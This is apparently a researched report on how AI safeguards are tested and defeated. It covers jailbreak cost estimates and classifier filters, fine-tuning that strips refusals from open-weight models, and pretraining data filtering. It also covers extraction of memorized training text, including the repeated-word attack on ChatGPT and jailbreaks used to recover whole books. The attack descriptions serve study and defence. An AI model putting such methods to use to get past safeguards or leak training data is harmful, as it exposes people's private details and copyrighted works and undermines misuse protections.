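These gaps also help explain why people disagree about jailbreaks. A company may publish test results that make a new model look very robust, and within hours someone posts a screenshot on social media of the model writing something vile. Davies points out that both can be right, because the company tested biological misuse and the poster asked for something else. Even a real jailbreak may have produced nothing more harmful than an insult. Readers also can't tell from a screenshot whether the poster found a universal jailbreak, got a lucky answer or made it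 up. To find out, someone else has to repeat the attack and try it on more than one request.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, has proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how wide a range of requests they cover and how easy they are to use. It is modeled on the scoring system that security specialists already use for software flaws.

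### How classifier filters raised the cost

AISI links the progress against biological misuse to safeguards that companies added on top of ordinary refusal training, such as Anthropic's classifier filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described the first version of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025.

Anthropic began with a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and what they should block. A language model used the list to generate many example requests and answers, and rewrote many of them in other languages and styles. Anthropic then trained two filters on these examples, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can extend the list and retrain the filters. This directly addresses the coverage problem, because generating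 thousands of refusal examples is much cheaper than paying people to write them.

Anthropic tested a prototype safeguard by offering outside red teamers up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The red teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them got answers to all ten. But the prototype blocked too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be fit for customers.

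Sharma and colleagues tested a revised version of their filters against 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By its own count, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This total isn't directly comparable to AISI's 7 hours, because a crowd of volunteers includes many people who try the same things and fail. Davies says his team also found a number of attacks on these filters, which it reported to Anthropic and helped to fix.

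*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) presents a successor that corrects a weakness in the original. The original answer filter read the answer without the question, so an attacker could try to obtain text that looked harmless on its own. The new filter reads the two together. To reduce computing, a lightweight monitor of the model's internal activity first screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding filter. This took about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the more demanding filter on everything. The system wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. In 1,700 hours of red teaming, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

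The 0.05% rate is an average over customers, most of whom never ask about biology, and the rate for biologists can be much higher. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to 542 biology prompts written by experts, some dangerous and some harmless. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rather than refused rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of the harmless prompts are close to the boundary with dangerous ones, so the set is harder than a typical biologist's questions.

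SecureBio runs the test repeatedly because a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most of the models it followed in October and early November were steady. But a company can loosen or tighten a filter without releasing a new model, so a measurement of a safeguard, whether in per cent or in hours, may not hold later.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures effort as the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

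FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 components, most of which it adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in hundreds of millions of ways. FAR.AI picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped any that failed on more than half. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then used the full set of 72 to test those that again worked on at least half.

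The cost estimate in *AI Security Leaderboard* imagines an attacker who works through attacks in the same economical way. In simplified form:

cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one works

The attacker tests each attack on 8 requests and runs the full 103 queries, the number needed for statistical confidence, only on those that pass. If one attack in ten passes, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 queries per attack, about a sixth of the queries needed to test every attack fully. FAR.AI also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten working jailbreaks that are all versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated ones. A model with only that one weakness therefore gets a higher price.

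The table shows the results by domain for this economical attacker, with attacks drawn at random.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
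| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower than those in the table, at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They are averages, calculated by dividing what FAR.AI spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. An attacker who needs only one jailbreak would probably pay closer to the figures in the table. An attacker who skipped the cheap first test would pay $719 to $954 per domain for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini. The ranking stays the same under every method FAR.AI tried, but "under $300" for Gemini is true only of the average per jailbreak.

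The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is a lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would. FAR.AI used this limit on the success rate to calculate the least an attacker should expect to spend. The bound depends on how extensively FAR.AI searched and is the same for every model where the search found nothing, so it can't show which of the two models is safer.

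Biology is the only domain in the table where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. This is consistent with AISI's finding that biological misuse is among the best-defended categories. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That is hard to reconcile with the biology result unless those answers did not meet the three-quarters threshold.

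However, the automated judge may have undercounted successes in biology, where it missed a third of the real ones, more than in any other domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten of the expert's attacks did reach 75% in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but none did against Grok 4.5. The biology results are still less certain than those for the other domains, and they matter most for biological weapons.

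A newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in every domain outside biology.

Skill made a large difference against the models with weak safeguards. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the expert's 500 attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random attacks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 and 18. None of the expert's attacks were universal in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, where the random attacks had also failed, or against their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

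This is consistent with AISI's record of breaking every system it tested. AISI's red teamers spend hours developing new attacks against a particular model, while FAR.AI set its attacks in advance and left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's responses. Such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest safeguards, but they cost much more and require a great many queries to the model. FAR.AI's formula leaves out the attacker's time, the cost of building the tools that FAR.AI already had, and the possibility that the model's provider closes the attacker's account partway through.

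The prices are for models that were new in July, and OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. On Gray Swan's per-attempt measure, OpenAI's newest models still resist biological and chemical requests better than Gemini 4 Neon, but only by a factor of about two to four. This result can't show whether Google has closed most of the gap, because Gray Swan uses different attacks and counts them differently.

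The effort needed to break the strongest model matters little to an attacker who is willing to switch. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, and FAR.AI's announcement describes the result as a race between the attacker finding a weak enough model and the attacker giving up or attracting attention. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes easy to get, which gives governments and others time to prepare. The length of that delay depends on how soon a weakly protected model catches up. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain, and a public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged.

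## Removing safeguards by retraining the model

Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need a jailbreak. They can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing, then ask for what they want in plain words, and no filter or company can block the request. The time and money needed to attack a hosted model are therefore a poor measure of how well an open-weight model is protected. That protection depends on how much training it takes to change the model's behaviour, which has usually been very little.

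### Why refusals come off so easily

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of refusals. Anyone else who has the model's parameters can retrain it in the same way on answers that comply with the requests.

A model needs an enormous amount of text to learn a subject such as virology, but much less training to stop refusing questions about it, because that training only has to change whether the model answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that calls the usual effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" on top of unchanged capabilities. A little more training on a related task can restore the hidden capability. It can also restore other things that developers trained a model to withhold, such as long passages of memorized books.

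In the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained a small Llama 2 model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both long obsolete. A few harmful examples removed most of the refusals, although the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples in safety training. The retrained models also complied with harmful requests unlike any in the examples. This fits the wrapper account, since so few examples could hardly have taught the models all those subjects.

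OpenAI hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and did not release its parameters, but customers could upload examples and have OpenAI fine-tune a private copy on them. In this case, the fine-tuning cost less than 20 cents. A company that sells this service can screen uploads for harmful text, but that is only a partial defense, because Qi and colleagues also removed refusals with examples that contained nothing overtly harmful.

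Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless public datasets, which people commonly use to make models more helpful, also weakened refusals, though less than harmful data did. They suggest that a model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt blamed the same conflict for jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues give the example of a business that fine-tunes a model to tutor high school students and relies on the original developer's safety work. The business could weaken the safeguards without noticing unless it tests the model again.

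### An exercise with an altered Llama 2

Within two days of Llama 2's release, people had published "uncensored" versions of its smallest model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested whether such a version would help someone seeking a biological weapon. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers chose one they thought unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

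Participants questioned both Meta's own chatbot version of the largest Llama 2 model and a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned not to refuse. The researchers had trained the copy further on virology papers, which did not appreciably affect its accuracy. Participants could also search the web.

The researchers told participants to state openly that they meant to kill people, whereas people in most chatbot tests hide their purpose. This was meant to ensure that even a model with the imperfect safeguards of 2023 would recognise and refuse the requests. Meta's version could then represent a future model that refuses almost all harmful requests, and the altered version could show how much of that protection would remain once anyone could retrain the model. Eleven of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to state their purpose.

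Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered one nearly always tried to, often after a remark about ethics or the law. None of the participants got enough information to succeed, though one came very close. Several concluded that a person with laboratory skills could succeed. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted a good deal of the participants' time.

When participants missed something important, Gopal and colleagues asked the altered model for it themselves, and got the information every time. They estimate that a user who could recognise the model's false answers would need about half an hour to get through the easiest route. But they had already written a checklist of everything such a user would need, so their results are better evidence of what the model contained than of what a novice would have got from it.

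The exercise compared a model that refused with one that complied, but had no group that used only the internet, so it can't show whether the compliant model helped people more than the internet alone would have. Some of the researchers accepted this in online discussion and agreed that the exercise does not establish that the open models of the time made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely. In the paper, they give the usual reply that a model makes public information easier to find and use, a claim that an internet-only group would have tested.

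The wider debate had the same weakness. *Propaganda or Science* examined the biological evidence cited in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. It traced that evidence to a single experiment without a control group, apart from statements by Anthropic, whose data outsiders could not see. The Llama 2 exercise is not independent of the MIT classroom test, because Kevin Esvelt was the senior researcher on both.

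The finding about safeguards doesn't depend on a comparison group. Gopal and colleagues put the computing cost of training the largest Llama 2 at about $5 million and the cost of making the uncensored version at $200. That version lost the safeguards from Meta's safety work, which had involved hundreds of red teamers.

### OpenAI's test of its own open models

Developers of open-weight models usually reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker may use a modified version. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the two open-weight models on which the NBC News jailbreak nearly always worked. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that testing for an open-weight release should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model.

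*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the larger model. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without loss of general ability. They then gave it a web browser and trained it to be as good as possible at biology.

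One test asks long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals, which had masked existing ability, and from giving the model a browser. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

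OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3 to decide whether gpt-oss-120b was too dangerous to release. It had placed o3, a hosted model, below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the rest. In outside tests by SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High, even after the retraining.

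Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with open models that people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level gpt-oss had reached before its extra training. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public. They had not retrained the other models, so they probably overstated this increase.

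This was a much harder test than counting refusals, and OpenAI published results that a less candid company might have withheld. But OpenAI was judging its own product before a launch it wanted. The training sets were small, and most of the tests measured harmless skills as proxies for dangerous ones. An attacker might also have done better by training the model on the dangerous text that OpenAI had removed before pretraining.

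I put more weight on a problem Wallace and colleagues raise themselves. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the open models already available, each release can pass and raise the baseline for the next, until the models reach a dangerous level. They therefore want developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the added risk.

Open models have improved since then. The UK AI Security Institute found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating one of its hosted products as having High capability in biology, as a precaution. If the gap in biology is similar to the one in hacking, open models as capable as that product probably existed by the spring of 2026.

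### Leaving dangerous text out of pretraining

If retraining exposes knowledge that refusals had hidden, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it by filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several other biology datasets. The halving seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the halving.

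O'Brien and colleagues tested more thorough filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded any document that contained two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

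The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the original test, a model could score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and reasoning, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

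The filtered models also resisted retraining far better than earlier safeguards, which people could undo with a few hundred training steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, and the models still did worse than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text did not bring the knowledge back. A business that adapted such a model for its own purposes would therefore not restore that knowledge by accident, though it might accidentally undo refusals this way.

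Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and a model with a search tool could find such passages itself. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped defend against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits how much the model adds in such cases.

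Filtering also does less against bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise scientific facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not on tendencies such as writing abusive text. A fraudulent email requires no rare facts, so I expect filtering to do little against fraud.

Anthropic's results were more modest. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. This cut the model's score on a test of harmful capabilities by a third, measured relative to random guessing, and left its useful abilities intact.

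How long filtering holds against a determined attacker depends on which resources the attacker lacks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much, but they expect finding suitable training text to be the bigger obstacle. The fairly harmless collection they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and making a truly dangerous one would require rarer expertise.

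That obstacle mostly disappears with protein language models. They learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from text, and most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting them and barely affected predictions for other proteins. The gap on viral proteins was wider for larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size.

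Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. This restored almost all of their performance on viral proteins, for less than $80 in computing even with the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. But a model with 20 times as many parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing to recover, so filtering might be harder to undo in much larger models. They tested only one kind of protein model, usually with a single training run at each size, and they measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm.

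Their results suggest that controlling access to new and dangerous data could still help, because the models learned about a group of viruses mainly from data on that group and did not work it out from data on others. The Frontier Model Forum also warns, in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), that fine-tuning may partly restore what developers filtered out. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a 2026 case study for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken this kind of safeguard in a biological model. They nevertheless rate the present risk of misuse as low.

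### What a developer cannot take back

When a safeguard fails, a company that hosts its model can retrain the filter, close accounts, withdraw the model or stop selling fine-tuning, though several companies have been slow or careless about this. Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can't change their copies or find out what they do with them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) lists what a developer can still do. The developer can take down the official download, which slows the model's spread, or publish a safer and better model so that people lose interest in the old one. It can also supply filters with the model. Users can switch these off, but they still help honest businesses and may stop an unsophisticated attacker.

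Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before release. The UK AI Security Institute considers careful selection of the training data and audits in which testers can retrain the model to be among the most important measures. A developer can also release a model in stages, watching how people use it before publishing the parameters. But even a good audit covers only the attacks the testers thought of. Attackers can keep looking for better ones for years after release, while the copies they attack stay the same.

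Open release also has large benefits. It lets outsiders study how models work, allows many more people to look for faults, and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Much of the evidence about retraining exists because Meta published Llama 2. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could examine them, but withheld the dangerous text they had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, whose work shows how cheaply people can undo filtering, did not release their models.

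Gopal and colleagues, who describe themselves as makers of open-source software, wrote that they "profoundly regret these findings". They thought that openly releasing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would. They proposed that developers who release a model's parameters, or fail to keep them secure, be liable for catastrophes that follow and be required to carry insurance. Premiums would rise with the model's biological capability. An insurer would have to know what the model could do after retraining to set a fair premium.

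## Recovering training data from models

A model's parameters store passages of its training text, and refusal training can hide these as well as dangerous knowledge. Researchers have got deployed chatbots to print thousands of these passages, including people's contact details and nearly the whole of some novels. Ordinary testing had suggested that one of these chatbots revealed almost none of its training text.

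### Why models memorize

A model can learn to predict most of its training text from grammar, facts and style. But no general pattern predicts the digits of a telephone number, so the model can get them right only by memorizing them. A model is also more likely to memorize a passage that is repeated in its training data, because each copy adjusts the parameters in the same direction.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, which found that models memorize more when they are larger and when their training data contains more repetition. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), compared two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. Long passages copied from public web data made up about 0.29% of the output from the version with 7 billion parameters and 0.79% from the version with 65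 billion.

Developers add to the repetition when they train a model on the same data several times. They often train a small model for longer than would otherwise be efficient, because small models are cheaper to run for millions of users. Nasr and colleagues suspect this longer training is one reason ChatGPT memorized so much.

Prompt length also affects whether training data can be recovered, as *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. The words "The committee decided" could begin thousands of different sentences, but the first fifty words of a particular press release may have only one continuation in the training data.

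### What counts as recovered text

A passage is extractable if someone who has never seen the training data can write a prompt that makes the model output it. It is discoverable if the model outputs the rest of the passage when given its opening. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it outputs the other 50.

Extractable text, which someone can recover without having the training data, is the better measure of a leak, because a stranger looking for private telephone numbers does not have the passages that contain them. Discoverable text, which a model reproduces when given the opening of a training passage, is much easier for a developer to measure. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used such openings in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* and found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters,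 had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Nasr and colleagues later tested the same model on 16,647 passages from its training data. They recovered 5,010 by supplying the openings and 2,417 by prompting with random snippets of Wikipedia, including 618 that the openings had missed. The passages came from a collection made for studying memorization, so these recovery rates are much higher than they would be for the training data as a whole.

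In either case, someone has to show that the output came from memory. A short match is weak evidence, because a model can also produce a short passage by chance. The probability that a model outputs a passage is the product of its probabilities for each successive token. If a passage is predictable but not memorized, and each token has a 50% chance, the model will produce 10 tokens of it about once in 1,000 attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in a thousand trillion.

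Researchers therefore usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this length by comparing training data with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that figure to be safe.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter check, which repeats the test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed 7.54% of the 10-token endings from its training data, but also 1.84% of those from new entries, so about a quarter of its apparent successes could have come from good guessing.

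To judge a single passage, they compare its score (how readily the model produces it) with the scores of N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If a passage from the training data scores higher than all 99 unseen passages, p is 1/100, which is fairly good evidence of memorization. The comparison also shows when a prompt gives away the answer. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the seen and unseen passages get the same score.

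Memorized text cannot always be recovered in practice. By one test, a 50-token passage from a book can count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model's chance of producing it is only 10⁻²¹, which is too low for anyone ever to see it.

Email addresses are harder to identify as leaks because they are short and follow patterns. A model that has learned a company's address format can generate an employee's address from their name, so even a working address may not be a leak. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025) includes addresses generated by GPT-2 XL, only some of which were in the training data. A reader could not tell which ones from the addresses alone.

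### The first extractions, from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported the first large demonstration in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that anyone could download. They generated 600,000 samples of about 200 words each, according to a blog post that Schneier (2021) quotes in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*.

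The model had made up most of this text, so the researchers needed a way to find the memorized parts. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes one method, which compares two equally accurate models. If one is very confident about a passage and the other is not, the first has probably memorized it. Another method compares the model's confidence with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. The model is confident about both a list of repeated words and a memorized address, but the program can shrink only the list by much.

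The researchers picked 1,800 promising samples, searched for them on the web by hand, and found that 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. According to *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), 46 of the 604 named people outside news stories and 32 gave somebody's contact details. One set of details belonged to a researcher who had once put them online.

The need for manual checking limited the number of examples found, according to Google's account, and nobody had checked the other 598,200 samples. The problem looked tiny because only 604 examples had come from 40 gigabytes of training data, but Nasr and colleagues later showed that the attack had worked far better than anyone could tell at the time.

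### What ChatGPT had memorized

Nasr and colleagues automated the manual search. They first ran the GPT-2 attack on nine open models whose training data was public, generating a billion tokens from each and looking up the output in that data. Each model yielded several hundred thousand to several million different memorized sequences of 50 tokens. For models with secret training data, they combined four public collections into 9 terabytes of web text and searched that instead.

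ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, seemed to be an exception. When the researchers asked it to continue random snippets, it usually replied like a helpful assistant. Only 0.02% of 50 million tokens belonged to a copied passage, compared with 0.85% for a closely related OpenAI model that had not been trained for conversation. The lower rate made it look as if OpenAI's safety training had solved the problem.

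In July 2023, the researcher Milad Nasr was working on a different attack when he noticed that ChatGPT behaved oddly if a prompt kept repeating a word. When asked to repeat one word forever, it would do so several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. The attack made ChatGPT output memorized text about 150 times as often as in normal use. In its strongest form, more than 5% of the output was copied text.

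Nobody is sure why this worked, but the researchers suspect that repeating one word many times affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in pretraining. After that marker, a model ignores what came before and starts a new document, so ChatGPT may have stopped acting as an assistant and gone back to writing web text.

The attack recovered more than 10,000 different memorized passages for $200 in fees. The longest, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Others came from novels, poems, research papers, dating sites and computer code. The researchers estimate that they would have recovered about a gigabyte with a bigger budget, but this assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages at the rate they had seen in a smaller open model.

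They also labelled 15,000 of the outputs for personal information and searched their web collection for whatever they found. They confirmed memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% had a confirmed match. The category was broad and included fax numbers and web addresses. The researchers estimated that they had recovered the details of dozens of individuals.

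The researchers checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine and found copied text in 150 of them. The automatic search of their own collection had found it in only 70, so the count of 10,000 passages is an underestimate.

In another experiment, the researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. It produced the exact ending only 3.5% of the time, although it had already output every passage in full. The related model without conversational training produced 75% of the endings. Safety training had made ChatGPT unlikely to continue the passages but had not removed them from the model.

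A developer who ran only the standard test on the finished chatbot would therefore have concluded that it had memorized very little. In *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, their plain-language account, Nasr and colleagues write that about 100 million people were using ChatGPT every week and, as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed how often it could leak training data. A few other people had found the repeated-word trick that August but didn't realize that the strange text it produced came from the training data.

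The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing on 28 November. OpenAI had blocked the attack by then. When 404 Media tried it for the article *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused.

Nasr and colleagues describe this kind of fix as a patch for one exploit. A filter can easily catch prompts that repeat a word, but the memorized text stays in the model's parameters, where a different attack may reach it. In 2024, some of the same team confirmed this for ChatGPT by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's service and recovering pieces of New York Times articles.

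### Whole books from four chatbots

The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short and random. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether someone could recover a particular long work. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models.

Researchers gave four models the opening sentence or so of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until the model accepts one. Once a model had started, they repeatedly asked it to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so everything after the opening came from the model.

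Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in the right order in long, almost exact passages:

near-verbatim recall = matched words / words in the book

A program finds every run of words that appears in both the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining passages if they are no more than ten words apart, and counts only passages with at least 100 matching words.

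For example, Grok 3 reproduced a 21-word sentence from *The Catcher in the Rye* with one word wrong. In the novel, Holden Caulfield says of old people that "they can get a big bang out of buying a blanket", and Grok 3 wrote "kick" instead of "bang". The program first finds a run of 15 matching words and another of 5, separated by the wrong word. It then joins the two runs and counts 20 words, excluding the wrong one. On its own, the sentence would pass the first filter but not the second, so it counts only if the surrounding text also matches.

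The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Jailbreak needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes, after 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes, after 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

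Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and for one of the thirteen books, extraction failed at the first step on all four models. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok was about 3,700 words.

GPT-4.1's score understates how much it had memorized, because the model stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. Ahmed and colleagues recovered more when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried requests that it had refused. They warn against ranking the four models by these figures, because they adjusted the procedure separately for each one and mostly report the best run.

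The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it, so it is very unlikely that they produced the other books by skilful imitation. Some of the output was imitation, however. GPT-4.1's version of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and events but contained no passage long enough to count as recovered text.

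The researchers told the four companies about their findings on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, and the study can't show how much training data those have memorized or how easily it can be extracted.

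### Fine-tuning and the disputed 90%

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues got past the safeguards another way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. Then they gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and collected 100 outputs for each passage.

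The study is best known for finding that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% on average, with no copied run longer than 26 words. The three models averaged 35% after fine-tuning on other books by the same author, and 49% when the researchers fine-tuned them only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on books by other authors. The longest exact run was more than 460 words.

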